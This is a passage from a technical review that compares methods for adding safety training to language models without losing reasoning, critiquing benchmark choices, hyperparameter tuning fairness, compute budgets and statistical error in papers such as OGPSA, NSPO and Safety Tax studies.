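The comparison with plain training has a clearer pattern. After supervised training, OGPSA is 1 to 3 points worse on StrongReject and 3 to 7 points better on IFEval, in Llama and in all three sizes of Qwen. After DPO, it is better on both in all three sizes of Qwen. These are single runs without error bars, but a difference in the same direction across models is less likely to be luck.

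Some of the margins are still tiny. IFEval has 541 prompts, so OGPSA's 0.18-point lead over plain DPO on Qwen2.5-7B amounts to one prompt. OGPSA also scores higher than GPM, an older projection method, by 0.7 points on StrongReject and six prompts on IFEval. Without repeated runs, it is unclear which of those two methods is better.

### The choice of benchmarks and the average

The strong Qwen result depends on using IFEval as the second axis. OGPSA beats the tested merge on nine of ten benchmarks, but the merge scores higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (72.93 to 70.64). If MMLU replaces IFEval, the two models represent different trade-offs. Dominance on all ten benchmarks is a very demanding standard, because one method rarely beats another on every benchmark when there are many.

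Safety tests can also rank methods differently. After supervised training of Qwen2.5-7B, the plainly trained model scores better than the OGPSA model on StrongReject. But I-GCG, an attack that searches for text to break a refusal, succeeds 26% of the time against the OGPSA model and 32% against the plainly trained one.

The benchmarks provide little evidence about reasoning. On GPQA, the Llama model starts at 22.90%, below the 25% it would get by guessing among four options, so it has hardly any measurable ability to lose. Qwen starts at 34.18%. Its score after supervised training is within about half a point of that with plain training, merging or OGPSA, but falls to 23.57% with replay. GPQA can therefore reveal a large failure in Qwen but doesn't distinguish between the leading methods.

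The paper also tests OGPSA on mathematics, but compares it only with plain training. After supervised training, the AIME 2024 score is 9.22% with OGPSA and 8.82% with plain training, an average difference of about 0.12 problems out of thirty. The comparison doesn't include the starting model's scores, so readers can't calculate the safety tax for either method.

OGPSA has the highest "average gain" in all six combinations. The published figures match the mean, over ten benchmarks, of each score's percentage change from the starting model, so the same change in points counts for far more on a benchmark with a low starting score. On Llama after supervised training, OGPSA's average gain is 31.50%, compared with 20.19% for plain training. SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, accounts for the whole lead of 11.3 points, because the differences on the other nine benchmarks cancel out almost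 exactly. The starting model gets 1.90% of SimpleQA questions right, the plainly trained one 0.72% and the OGPSA one 2.88%.

In the Qwen results after both training stages, about 7.5 of the 8.8 points of OGPSA's lead in average score come from SimpleQA. The paper warns that this average mixes very different benchmarks, and it treats the individual scores as its primary evidence, but those scores also need care. On HHH, a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, the main comparison gives OGPSA 89.97 after supervised training on Qwen, while the appendix gives 87.07 for what appears to be the same setting. Plain training scores 88.34, so OGPSA is ahead by the first figure and behind by the second.

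### What one EWC row can show

Alssum and colleagues studied the reverse problem by fine-tuning a safety-trained LLaMA2-7B on school mathematics (GSM8K), film-review sentiment (SST2) or code. Each table cell gives the attack success rate (lower is better), followed by accuracy on the new task.

| Method | GSM8K | SST2 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
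| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |

EWC's penalty seems too weak on GSM8K and too strong on code. On GSM8K, the model keeps most of the new skill but loses much of its safety. On code, EWC protects safety far better but cuts accuracy by more than half. Using the same penalty weight for both tasks could produce this pattern. The paper reports using the same training hyperparameters across tasks and models, but it doesn't give the EWC weight or make clear whether it was one of them.

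A better weight for EWC might change the GSM8K result. Compared with plain fine-tuning, EWC lowered attack success by 21.2 points and accuracy by one point, or five questions out of 500. If a larger weight kept lowering both in the same proportion, EWC could match DER's 0.5% attack success with an accuracy of about 21.7%, close to DER's 22.0%. Five questions are far too few to establish that proportion, so the comparison is still open.

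The missing weight matters much less on code. A-GEM gets the same accuracy as plain fine-tuning with an attack success rate of 0.4%. To avoid being dominated, EWC would need to learn code better than plain fine-tuning or push attack success below 0.4%. A smaller weight might recover much of the lost accuracy, but it would probably weaken safety and seems unlikely to beat A-GEM. The evidence therefore supports preferring A-GEM to EWC on code, but we can infer little from it about EWC's best performance on GSM8K.

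Alssum and colleagues also used the results at these single settings to choose which methods to test further. They tested DER, A-GEM and LwF with 10% of the user's data harmful, and left out EWC, Refresh Learning and MagMax. DER did well in these tests, and on GSM8K it also dominated LwF in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. DER's advantage over LwF therefore appears in more than one model, but each method was still tested at only one strength setting.

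LwF's results are harder to interpret. Its GSM8K and SST2 scores with 10% harmful data match its clean-data scores to one decimal place. When the harmful share doubles to 20%, its attack success rate on GSM8K rises from 2.7% to 55.6%. The matching scores may be a copying error. If they are correct, the same LwF setting can go from good protection to almost none after a modest change in the data.

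### NSPO and its rivals' default settings

At ICLR 2026, Niu and colleagues presented NSPO, which confines safety updates to directions that general prompts hardly use. They compared it with eight other methods on seven safety tests and seven general ones. Three of those methods illustrate the comparison: DPO-S, which is DPO trained on safety labels; W-DOOR, which combines refusal training with unlearning of harmful answers; and BFPO, which learns from safety and helpfulness labels together.

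Each cell gives attack success on SORRY-Bench, where lower is better, and then accuracy on the MATH benchmark.

| Method | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.15 / 27.55 | 41.88 / 74.80 |
| DPO-S | 14.83 / 22.85 | 40.91 / 74.27 |
| W-DOOR | 30.46 / 20.11 | 15.00 / 37.15 |
| BFPO | 29.73 / 28.10 | 34.31 / 74.55 |
| NSPO | 16.81 / 27.10 | 19.54 / 75.05 |

NSPO dominates DPO-S and BFPO on Qwen. It leads BFPO by nearly 15 points in safety and by a small margin in mathematics. On Llama, NSPO is again much safer than BFPO but scores a point lower on MATH, so the two methods make different trade-offs. A developer might well prefer NSPO's, but a BFPO run with more weight on safety could come close to it.

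With the same settings, DPO-S and W-DOOR had very different effects on Qwen and Llama. DPO-S barely changed Qwen, but in Llama it more than halved attack success and lowered the MATH score by nearly 5 points. W-DOOR made Qwen very safe and halved its mathematics score, but it only slightly affected Llama's safety. Niu and colleagues used one set of hyperparameters for DPO and took those for most other baselines from the original code. Those defaults are a reasonable choice, but they put each method at a different point on its trade-off curve depending on the model.

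The training algorithms also differ. NSPO uses reinforcement learning with rewards from a safety classifier, while DPO-S and BFPO learn from labelled answers. NSPO's advantage over them may come partly from that reward. The closest control is the same reinforcement learning with a KL penalty instead of the projection, but Niu and colleagues ran it at only one penalty weight.

They report standard deviations over three independent runs, which is more than the other two papers offer. Several of those figures look like something else, though. With n test questions and accuracy p, the standard error from the limited number of questions is

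√(p(1 − p)/n).

With GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the starting Qwen model's accuracy of 81.65% has a binomial standard error of 1.07 points, which equals the reported standard deviation. NSPO's reported figure of 1.06 also matches this formula. The formula measures uncertainty from the choice of test questions and leaves out differences between training runs.

NSPO's other experiments suggest that its scores vary more between runs than the main results imply. Its main SORRY-Bench score on Qwen is 19.54%, with a reported standard deviation of 0.01, but what appears to be the same configuration scores 21.82%, 22.95% and 23.86% in three later comparisons. A spread of four points would not erase NSPO's safety lead over BFPO, but it means that differences of a point or two, including some on the other safety tests, are too small to rank the methods.

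### Choosing examples by gradient size

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, also study the reverse problem, but they change the training data instead of the update rule. They measure the gradient size of each training example. Very large gradients often occur when the new data require a terse answer and the model would normally write a long one. They train the model on examples close to the median gradient size.

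Bach and colleagues selected 3,000 of the 15,000 harmless examples in the Dolly dataset in three ways. Attack success on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, to 12.7% with a random selection, and to 5.8% with moderate-gradient examples. The order was the same for Llama. Using equal numbers of examples is a good control, but larger gradients can also move the model further in the same number of steps. They report that clipping the gradients was not enough to solve the problem, which suggests that the type of example matters too.

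They also compared moderate gradients with the smallest ones, using 20% of the data each time. The smallest gradients gave better safety in all three models, and moderate gradients gave better task performance. Bach and colleagues call this a clean Pareto trade-off. They varied the share of data for moderate selection in one of the models, Qwen3-4B, and those results complicate the picture:

| Selection | Share of data | Attack success | Task average | TruthfulQA |
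|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gradients | 20% | 3.0 | 56.3 | 48.6 |
| Moderate gradients | 10% | 2.7 | 59.3 | 43.3 |
| Moderate gradients | 20% | 6.0 | 58.1 | 42.8 |
| Moderate gradients | 40% | 5.5 | 57.1 | 43.9 |
| Moderate gradients | 60% | 6.6 | 57.2 | 42.2 |

Moderate selection with 10% of the data is both safer and better at the tasks than selecting the smallest gradients with 20%. Changing one setting turned an apparent trade-off into dominance on these two scores, although selecting the smallest gradients still does better on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. Selecting the smallest gradients might also work better with 10% of the data, but the comparison does not include that run.

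The 10% setting also beats every other share of data on both safety and task performance. Bach and colleagues describe it as slightly safer "at marginal task performance cost", but its task score is the highest. They still recommend 20% as the default. The results cover only one model, and the scores are reported without error estimates, so the most cautious conclusion is that moderate selection reduces the loss of safety over a wide range, while the best share of data is undecided.

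### How much of each curve did the papers test?

This table compares these four papers with two studies from earlier sections that explored their trade-offs more fully. "Favoured method" means the method each paper proposes or recommends.

| Source | Favoured method | Rivals | Error estimates | Safety scores | Reasoning scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* | Several reference sets, sample sizes and refresh intervals | One setting each | None | Four tests, plus I-GCG | GPQA; GSM8K and AIME against plain training only |
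| Alssum and colleagues | One strength, three sizes of stored safety data | One setting each, except Lisa (an earlier safety method), which has three sizes of safety data | None | Attack success on three datasets; over-refusal | GSM8K, code |
| Niu and colleagues | Several thresholds, sample sizes and data sources | One setting each, mostly official defaults | Three runs, with the doubts above | Attack success on seven datasets | GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench, code |
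| Bach and colleagues, Qwen3-4B comparison | Four shares of data | One share for the smallest gradients | None beside the scores | Attack success | HellaSwag (common sense) |
| Azarbal and colleagues | Several strengths of the KL penalty | Several for DPO, one for gradient projection | Intervals over six seeds in one experiment | Acceptable answers to general questions | Greatest common divisors |
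| Dherin and colleagues | 16 strengths | The original instruction | Intervals from repeated answers | Attack success, over-refusal | None |

The OGPSA, NSPO and gradient-based selection papers all report more settings for the proposed method than for its rivals. The extra runs help show whether the new method is sensitive to its settings, but not what the rivals could achieve at other settings.

Comparing the methods at several strengths each would take a lot of compute. Niu and colleagues report about four hours per training run, usually on four GPUs. Testing nine methods at one strength each, on two models with three seeds, requires 54 runs, or at least 864 GPU-hours. Testing five strengths of each method would raise that to 270 runs and at least 4,320 GPU-hours, not counting time on the fourteen benchmarks. A university group could reasonably use that compute for more models or tests instead.

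The tested points are also useful on their own. A developer who plans to use a method with its published defaults may learn more from a default run than from a carefully tuned one. If a new method beats several others on both safety and reasoning across different models, as NSPO does on Qwen and partly on Llama, it is a strong candidate even without a complete frontier.

Researchers can often resolve the important uncertainty with a few extra runs near the disputed point. For OGPSA on Llama, the useful check is a merge with a StrongReject score near 95, which requires testing only a few mixing weights. For EWC on GSM8K, testing two or three larger penalty weights would show whether attack success can fall to the level of DER or A-GEM before accuracy drops below theirs.

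## How far does the ranking depend on how well each method was tuned?

Testing a method at more strengths fills gaps in its curve, but the whole curve can still be misplaced. Every run also needs a learning rate, a batch size (the number of examples used for each update) and a number of epochs. These are nuisance settings, which a researcher has to choose but isn't trying to compare. If they suit one method better than another, the second method's frontier can look worse at every strength, and testing more strengths won't show why.

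### Which settings move the whole curve?

The learning rate can be both a strength setting and a nuisance setting. A low rate keeps the model near its starting point, so changing the rate may only move the model along the same trade-off curve. Plotting runs at several rates together shows whether it does. If they all fall on one curve, the rate acts as a second strength setting and does little harm to the comparison. If the runs at one rate dominate those at another, ranking the method fairly requires the better rate.

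The best learning rate can also change along the curve. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) draws on the classical result that gradient descent on a quadratic loss diverges once the learning rate exceeds 2/c, where c is the steepest curvature. A penalty adds curvature. In the two-weight example from earlier, the steepest curvature under EWC is 1 + 10λ, so a rate of 0.1 is stable only while λ is below 1.9. Someone who chose that rate for plain training and kept it for the whole sweep would see training diverge at higher λ, and might blame EWC. Language models are usually trained with the optimiser Adam, which rescales each weight's step, so this exact limit doesn't carry over, but it still seems wise to check the rate at both ends of a sweep.

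The choice of tuning target can also change the result. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* compared supervised learning with self-distillation (SDFT) and chose each method's settings in two ways, either by the gain on the new task alone or by that gain minus the average loss on old abilities. The scores below are gain minus loss on Qwen2.5-7B, in points.

| New task | Settings chosen by | Supervised | SDFT | SDFT's lead |
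|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Gain alone | 28.3 | 31.9 | 3.6 |
| Chemistry | Gain minus loss | 33.2 | 33.8 | 0.6 |
| US bar exam | Gain alone | 13.4 | 18.3 | 4.9 |
| US bar exam | Gain minus loss | 13.4 | 21.3 | 7.9 |

Better tuning nearly closed the gap between methods in chemistry but widened it on the bar exam. In chemistry, choosing settings only by new-task gain raised supervised learning's new-task score by 2.2 points but lowered its score on old abilities by 7.1 points. A safety team that picks its learning rate by refusal rate alone similarly risks losing more in other abilities than it gains in refusals.

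### What larger benchmarks found

Researchers had already run into this problem when comparing optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Teja S, Mai and colleagues, 2020) tested variants of Adam and of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on nine tasks. The researchers trained a large pool of models with random hyperparameter settings, then repeatedly drew from the pool to simulate hyperparameter searches of different sizes.

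Tuning only Adam's learning rate was the most reliable choice at every budget. The SGD variants scored about 20% lower with few trials and about 10% lower with many, though on two of the tasks SGD became the better option late in the search. On the classification tasks, tuning all of Adam's settings did worse on average than tuning only its learning rate until the budget reached about 16 trials.

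In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021) ran a larger comparison of 15 optimisers on eight problems. They tuned each optimiser with budgets of 1, 25, 50 and 75 runs, and repeated its best setting with ten seeds. After 53,760 runs they found no clear winner, because the ranking often changed from one problem to the next. Trying several optimisers with default settings worked about as well as tuning one of them. If that holds for anti-forgetting methods, a developer could reasonably pick one by trying several at their defaults, although the result wouldn't show which method has the best frontier.

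The largest recent evidence comes from robotics and games. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies (action-choosing models) from fixed recordings of earlier behaviour. They compared ten algorithms across 114 datasets, with about 200 trials for most pairings of algorithm and dataset. On 49 datasets, they also ran the algorithms' original code with the published or closest available settings. BCQ beat IQL in those runs, but IQL did better after tuning.

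The number of trials needed for a stable ranking depended on the kind of task. In continuous control, such as moving a robot arm, most of the improvement in scores came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms was still settling after that. In Atari games, the ranking mostly settled within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising. Omi and colleagues suggest 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise.

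They also compared how much variation came from settings and from random seeds. Settings caused more variation than seeds in 92% of 731 pairs of algorithm and dataset, or 83% after they removed outlying settings. Among the best quarter of settings, the two caused about equal variation. It therefore makes sense to use early runs to try different settings, and later runs to repeat the few that did well with new seeds.

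These algorithms have many more settings to tune than a typical safety fine-tune, so a language model may need fewer than 25 trials. But the papers that propose anti-forgetting methods gave most of the competing methods only one trial.

### Plain LoRA and its variants

Lee and colleagues provide the clearest case for language models. They checked 64 papers that propose improved versions of LoRA and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. Only one considered learning rate, batch size and rank together.

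They then compared plain LoRA with up to nine variants on models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, searching a wide range of learning rates for each method. One variant, PiSSA, starts LoRA's add-on from the largest components of the original weights instead of from zero. The table gives mathematics accuracy for Gemma-3-1B at a batch size of 64, averaged over three runs.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | Ahead |
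|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12 | 13.67 | PiSSA by 4.55 |
| 0.0002 | 17.54 | 20.68 | PiSSA by 3.14 |
| 0.00063 | 20.46 | 19.11 | LoRA by 1.35 |
| 0.0011 | 19.83 | 15.53 | LoRA by 4.30 |
| Best of 12 rates | 20.46 | 20.68 | PiSSA by 0.22 |

Either method could appear to win clearly depending on the rate chosen, yet their best scores differ by less than the variation between runs. In the main comparisons on other models and tasks, the peak scores of the best and worst methods always differed by less than 2 points.

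The methods need different learning rates because the curvature of the loss differs at their starting points. On Qwen3-0.6B, PiSSA starts with about ten times LoRA's curvature and works best at about a tenth of LoRA's learning rate. For two other variants, the best rate was about 18 times lower than LoRA's.

Giving every method the same learning rate can be very unfair. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), plain LoRA averages about 90% on seven image-classification tasks at a rate of 0.001, while a variant called LoRA+ averages less than 12%. LoRA+ trains its two matrices at different rates, so the same nominal rate trains it differently from plain LoRA. Its score is so low that it probably reflects a failed run more than a bad method.

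Lee and colleagues measured only accuracy on the new task, and they point out that some LoRA variants may forget less than others. Two methods could reach the same peak accuracy and still have different frontiers, so the results don't show that all LoRA variants have the same safety tax. They do show that an advantage found at a single learning rate is weak evidence that one method is better.

### Can gentler training preserve safety by itself?

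*Tune for Retention* suggests that it often can, at least in the reverse problem of teaching a safe model something new. The experiments tested nine categories of old abilities, including resisting jailbreaks and refusing harmful requests. At high learning rates, most of the damage appeared in tests that required free-form answers, including both safety tests, while multiple-choice scores changed much less. The small losses described earlier, at lower rates and smaller batches, are averages over all nine categories.

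An average can hide a large loss of safety. A 2-point fall in the average across nine categories could come from an 18-point fall in refusals and no change in the other eight. A developer who cares about refusals should set a separate limit for them.

When safety is the new behaviour, a lower learning rate can protect reasoning, but it also slows the learning of refusals, and training for longer may not make up the difference. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, a third epoch at a low rate improved the new skill slightly, but two epochs at a higher rate still improved it more. A lower rate doesn't always reduce forgetting either, as the Qwen3-14B-Base case described earlier shows.

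The distance the weights had moved and the loss on the new task were much the same in runs that forgot badly and runs that didn't. The safety loss alone may therefore not show when to stop, so early stopping needs tests of the old abilities.

Some methods may be valuable mainly because they are easier to tune. *GeRe* (2025) reports that its method, which replays general text, kept a fairly strong MMLU score at learning rates where plain replay did not. If plain replay can match it after careful tuning, the advantage would appear only when the tuning budget is small, but that is the case for many developers.

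### Why do two papers disagree about LoRA?

Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA adds safety to reasoning models with little loss of reasoning. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, which proposes the projection method OGPSA, LoRA is a rival method and sometimes does very badly. These are its scores on GPQA (science questions) and IFEval (following instructions):

| Training | Llama3.1-8B GPQA | Llama3.1-8B IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B IFEval |
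|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.90 | 67.28 | 34.18 | 64.33 |
| Supervised, all weights | 24.58 | 57.12 | 34.18 | 57.30 |
| Supervised, LoRA | 24.92 | 51.20 | 32.83 | 51.39 |
| Supervised then DPO, all weights | 26.94 | 43.25 | 30.98 | 51.94 |
| Supervised then DPO, LoRA | 10.27 | 16.82 | 21.04 | 29.39 |

GPQA is the only ability test with LoRA scores in both papers, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman used only supervised training. In the other paper's matching rows, LoRA's GPQA score rises by 2 points on Llama and falls by 1.4 on Qwen. Llama starts below the 25% expected from guessing, so only the Qwen result is very informative, and it agrees with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's. The papers disagree mainly on instruction following and the second stage of training.

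The score of 10.27% is too low to be explained by forgotten science alone, because guessing would get about a quarter of the questions right. The model must often be failing to choose an option at all, perhaps because it refuses or answers in the wrong form. It also refused 80.8% of the toxic requests in the WildChat test, more than any other Llama model in the comparison. Training seems to have changed the model far too much.

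Many differences between the two papers could contribute:

| | *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* | Xue and Mirzasoleiman |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Two chat models | Three reasoning models, 7B to 14B |
| Abilities tested with LoRA | Instructions, facts, knowledge, science | Competition mathematics, science, code |
| LoRA learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Learning rate for all weights | 0.000001 | 0.00005 |
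| LoRA rank | Not reported | 1, on the feed-forward layers |
| Training | 3 epochs supervised, 1 epoch DPO, or both | 10 epochs supervised |
| Models scored | One per run | One per epoch |
| Safety data | 10,000 examples with refusals by GPT-4o-mini | DirectRefusal |
| Main safety test | StrongReject with two jailbreaks | StrongReject without jailbreaks |

The choice of learning rates may make LoRA look worse than it should in the OGPSA paper and better than it should in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's. In the OGPSA paper, LoRA's rate is 100 times the rate for training all the weights, and the paper reports no test of other LoRA rates. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same rate for LoRA and full training. That rate is 50 times the OGPSA paper's rate for full training, so their fully trained models may have lost more reasoning than they needed to.

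Even the nominal rates aren't directly comparable, because LoRA multiplies its update by α/r, where α is a fixed number and r is the rank. Xue and Mirzasoleiman report an α of 16, which gives a multiplier of 16 at rank 1 and 4 at rank 4. Their finding that rank 1 is enough may therefore be partly due to the larger multiplier. Lee and colleagues avoided this by setting α equal to r throughout.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also tested every epoch, so they could find a good model in the middle of a run even if later epochs damaged it. They tested ten checkpoints per model for LoRA and five for full training, which gave LoRA more chances to produce a good one. The OGPSA paper tested only the end of each stage, where any overshoot would be at its worst.

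The kind of ability probably matters as well. To explain why LoRA did worse on a small chat model, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyse a simplified linear system in which LoRA's damage to the old task is at most about

C(r − r_s)/d,

where C is a constant, r_s is the rank that the safety task needs, and d is the effective number of directions that the old ability uses. Extra rank does less harm when d is large, and they argue that d is larger for reasoning than for following instructions. The formula describes a fully trained model and contains no learning rate, so it can't tell us how much of the damage in the OGPSA paper came from overtraining.

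Results from DPO without the supervised stage give another reason to doubt that low rank is the cause. Llama scored 58.99 on IFEval with LoRA and 41.22 with full training. But the LoRA model was less safe, scoring 87.35 on StrongReject against 97.66 with full training, so the two models are at different points on the trade-off between safety and instruction following.

A researcher could settle most of this with only 16 supervised runs. They would train one chat model and one reasoning model, each with LoRA and with full updates at four learning rates, and score every epoch on GPQA, AIME and IFEval. If LoRA preserved both reasoning and instruction following at a lower learning rate, poor tuning would explain the bad result. If it preserved reasoning but lost instruction following at every rate, Xue and Mirzasoleiman's explanation would look much stronger.

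### Rules for an equal budget

A fair comparison gives every method the same number of tuning trials, including plain safety training and early stopping. Plain training with a well-chosen learning rate and stopping point is the simplest alternative to any new method, so a new method that only beats an untuned version of it may add nothing.

Search ranges need as much care as trial counts. If all methods are tuned over the same narrow range, those whose best rate lies outside it will be at a disadvantage. Teja S and colleagues treat the range as part of the method, so anyone who proposes an optimiser should say where to look for good settings. Where no such advice existed, they searched widely on a set of tasks, kept the settings that came within 20% of the best result, and used those to set the range for later searches.

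Omi and colleagues checked whether their search ranges were wide enough by comparing how often the best 10% of trials had a setting near the edge of its range with how often all trials did. The typical difference was only 0.1 percentage points, so the ranges probably didn't limit the algorithms' performance. If a method's best runs cluster at the lowest learning rate tested, the researcher should extend the range before ranking the method.

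Researchers should also select each method's run by the same rule, such as the highest validation accuracy among runs with a safety score of at least 90. They should fix this rule before the sweep begins.

A single budget still gives only one view, so results should show performance as a function of budget. With N random trials whose scores in rising order are v₁ to v_N, the expected best score from k random draws, with repeats allowed, is

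Σᵢ vᵢ [(i/N)ᵏ − ((i − 1)/N)ᵏ].

Suppose method E scores 60 at one in ten of its settings and 50 at the rest, while method F scores 55 at every setting. E's expected best score after k trials is 60 − 10 × 0.9ᵏ, which first exceeds 55 at the seventh trial. A developer who has only five runs should therefore choose F, even though E has the higher maximum score.

The same idea works for frontiers. A researcher can draw k runs at random from a finished sweep, keep the ones above the safety floor and record the best accuracy, then repeat this many times. Draws in which no run reaches the floor need to be counted separately, because an average over only the successful draws would hide how often the method fails to produce a safe model.

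### Equal trials or equal compute?

Counting trials is simple and doesn't depend on the hardware, but trials can take very different amounts of time. In the OGPSA paper, plain supervised safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes, OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes, and replay took 4 hours 5 minutes. Forty hours would be enough for 22 plain runs, 13 with OGPSA, or 9 with replay.

Whether the tuning budget limits training runs or tested models matters greatly for weight averaging, because one trained model can produce twenty averaged ones without further training. If each method is allowed twenty training runs, averaging could produce 400 models while the others produce twenty each. Limiting each method to twenty tested models would remove that advantage, but the comparison wouldn't reflect that averaging needs only one training run.

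For a developer choosing a method, equal compute seems fairer, provided it includes the compute used for testing, because the developer would benefit from a method that takes little compute to tune. Equal trials are better for asking which method has the best frontier when compute is unlimited, but then the budget should be large enough that more trials no longer help. Teja S and colleagues counted trials and found that their conclusions also held when they counted time. For anti-forgetting methods, the two measures might well lead to different conclusions, so it is worth plotting the results against both. Averaging's extra models also give it more chances of a lucky score, which is another reason to score the chosen models on fresh data.

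### What would a full comparison cost?

Suppose a group wants to compare six methods at seven strengths, with two learning rates and three seeds. That requires

6 × 7 × 2 × 3 = 252 runs.

If each run takes 0.167 hours (ten minutes) on eight GPUs, the total is about 337 GPU-hours, not counting evaluation. The same design would take about 3,660 GPU-hours if each run took 1 hour 49 minutes on eight GPUs.

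The easiest way to reduce compute is to avoid training the same model twice. If two of the six methods are weight averaging and early stopping, both can use the same plain training runs. With two learning rates and three seeds, these two methods need six runs in total, instead of the 84 they have in the full design. This reduces the total for all six methods to 174 runs, or about 232 GPU-hours.

The group can save more compute by adding seeds later. A first pass with one seed needs 58 runs, 56 for the four methods that require retraining and two for plain training. The group then trains the three most promising settings for each of those four methods with two new seeds, which adds 24 runs. Repeating plain training at both rates with the new seeds adds four. The total is 86 runs, or about 115 GPU-hours, roughly a third of the original compute. The final comparison should use only the new seeds,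 since the group chose the settings by their scores on the first one.

Two learning rates are few, given that the best rates for similar methods can differ by a factor of ten. With the compute needed for the original 252 runs, the group could try six rates with one seed each, and Omi and colleagues' results suggest that this would be a better first use of that compute.

A search can also skip most of the grid. *Tune for Retention* proposes starting with the smallest batch size and a middle learning rate. The next run uses a lower rate if old abilities fall by more than 2 points, and a higher rate otherwise. After the search over rates, one more run checks whether a larger batch helps. When applied to a finished sweep of supervised runs, this procedure needed four of the 21 configurations for each task. It found a model as good as the full sweep's best on two tasks and one 2.72 points worse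 on the third. The procedure assumes that forgetting increases with the learning rate, so it could go wrong in cases like Qwen3-14B-Base.

Evaluation can take more compute than training, especially for reasoning models. Xue and Mirzasoleiman sampled eight answers to each question and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer. On the 30 problems of AIME, each model could therefore generate up to 7.9 million tokens, about twice the number of input tokens in the OGPSA paper's plain safety training. Testing 252 models this way on AIME alone could take up to nearly two billion tokens.

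A few tests may be enough for choosing settings. *Tune for Retention* looked for sets of three test categories that would lead to the same settings as all nine, because scores in most of the nine rose and fell together. It used the chemistry task to pick MMLU, MATH and a test of refusing harmful requests. On the other two tasks, these three led to the same settings as all nine, for both supervised learning and SDFT. A group could use a short list like this during the search and save the full set of tests for the models it intends to report. The short list still has to include a test of long reasoning, or the search may favour settings that damage that ability.

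## Which reasoning tests can show a real loss, and what does contamination do to them?

A reasoning test can reveal a safety tax only if the starting model scores well above guessing. On AIME 2025, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 2.5% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores zero, so even a damaging method would look harmless on it. The test also needs answers that a program can check, and questions unlike the data the anti-forgetting method uses to protect reasoning.

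Scores near 100% cause a less obvious problem. Suppose safety training lowers the log-odds of solving each question, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a small amount δ. Accuracy then falls by about δp(1 − p). Dividing this by the standard error for n questions, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives the approximate loss in standard errors:

δ √(n p(1 − p)).

A question is most informative when the model has a 50% chance of solving it. If the model is right 95% of the time, the test needs about five times as many questions to detect the same δ.

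### How much of the SafeChain loss could be noise?

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of the difference between two models' scores as √(SE_A² + SE_B²). The table applies this formula to s1.1-32B before and after training on SafeChain in the Safety Tax experiment.

| Test | Questions | Before | After | Fewer correct | Standard error of the loss | Loss in standard errors |
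|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 3 | 12.2 | 0.8 |
| GPQA | 198 | 58.6 | 51.5 | 14 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 91.6 | 87.4 | 21 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

The usual threshold for significance is 1.96 standard errors, so only the MATH500 loss is significant on its own. The published average loss of 7.09 points is 1.6 standard errors from zero, because it gives the 30 AIME questions as much weight as the 500 from MATH500. If all 728 questions count equally, the model gets 38 fewer right, a loss of 2.7 standard errors. SafeChain therefore probably reduced this model's accuracy, but the AIME result adds almost nothing to the evidence.

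DirectRefusal's 42.8-point loss on MATH500 is clearly real, since it is nearly 17 standard errors. With SafeChain, DeepSeek32B answered two fewer of the 198 GPQA questions correctly, which is no evidence of a real loss.

### Comparing question by question

These errors are larger than necessary because they ignore the fact that both models answered the same questions. Let b be the number of questions that the model got right before safety training and wrong afterwards, and c the number that went the other way. The loss is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

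√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

On MATH500, the model lost 21 more questions than it gained (b − c = 21). The unpaired error of 1.9 points assumes that the two models' mistakes are unrelated, which would mean about 58 questions lost and 37 gained. If the model instead lost 30 and gained 9, the error would be 1.2 points and the loss 3.4 standard errors. The AIME loss isn't significant even with pairing. If the model lost three questions and gained none, and losses and gains were equally likely, all three changes would go the same way a quarter of the time.

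Papers rarely publish b and c. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found a rule of thumb that holds for many tests: the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. Using this rule would raise the three SafeChain results to about 1.2, 2.0 and 3.1 standard errors.

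*Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports b/n by itself, as a "Lost Score". This helps find the questions a model has lost, but random variation makes b positive even when the model has forgotten nothing, so c needs to be reported with it.

### Several answers to each question

A score varies because the test could have contained other questions, and because the model could have given other answers. Asking each question K times reduces only the second source:

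variance of the score = (V_questions + V_answers/K) / n.

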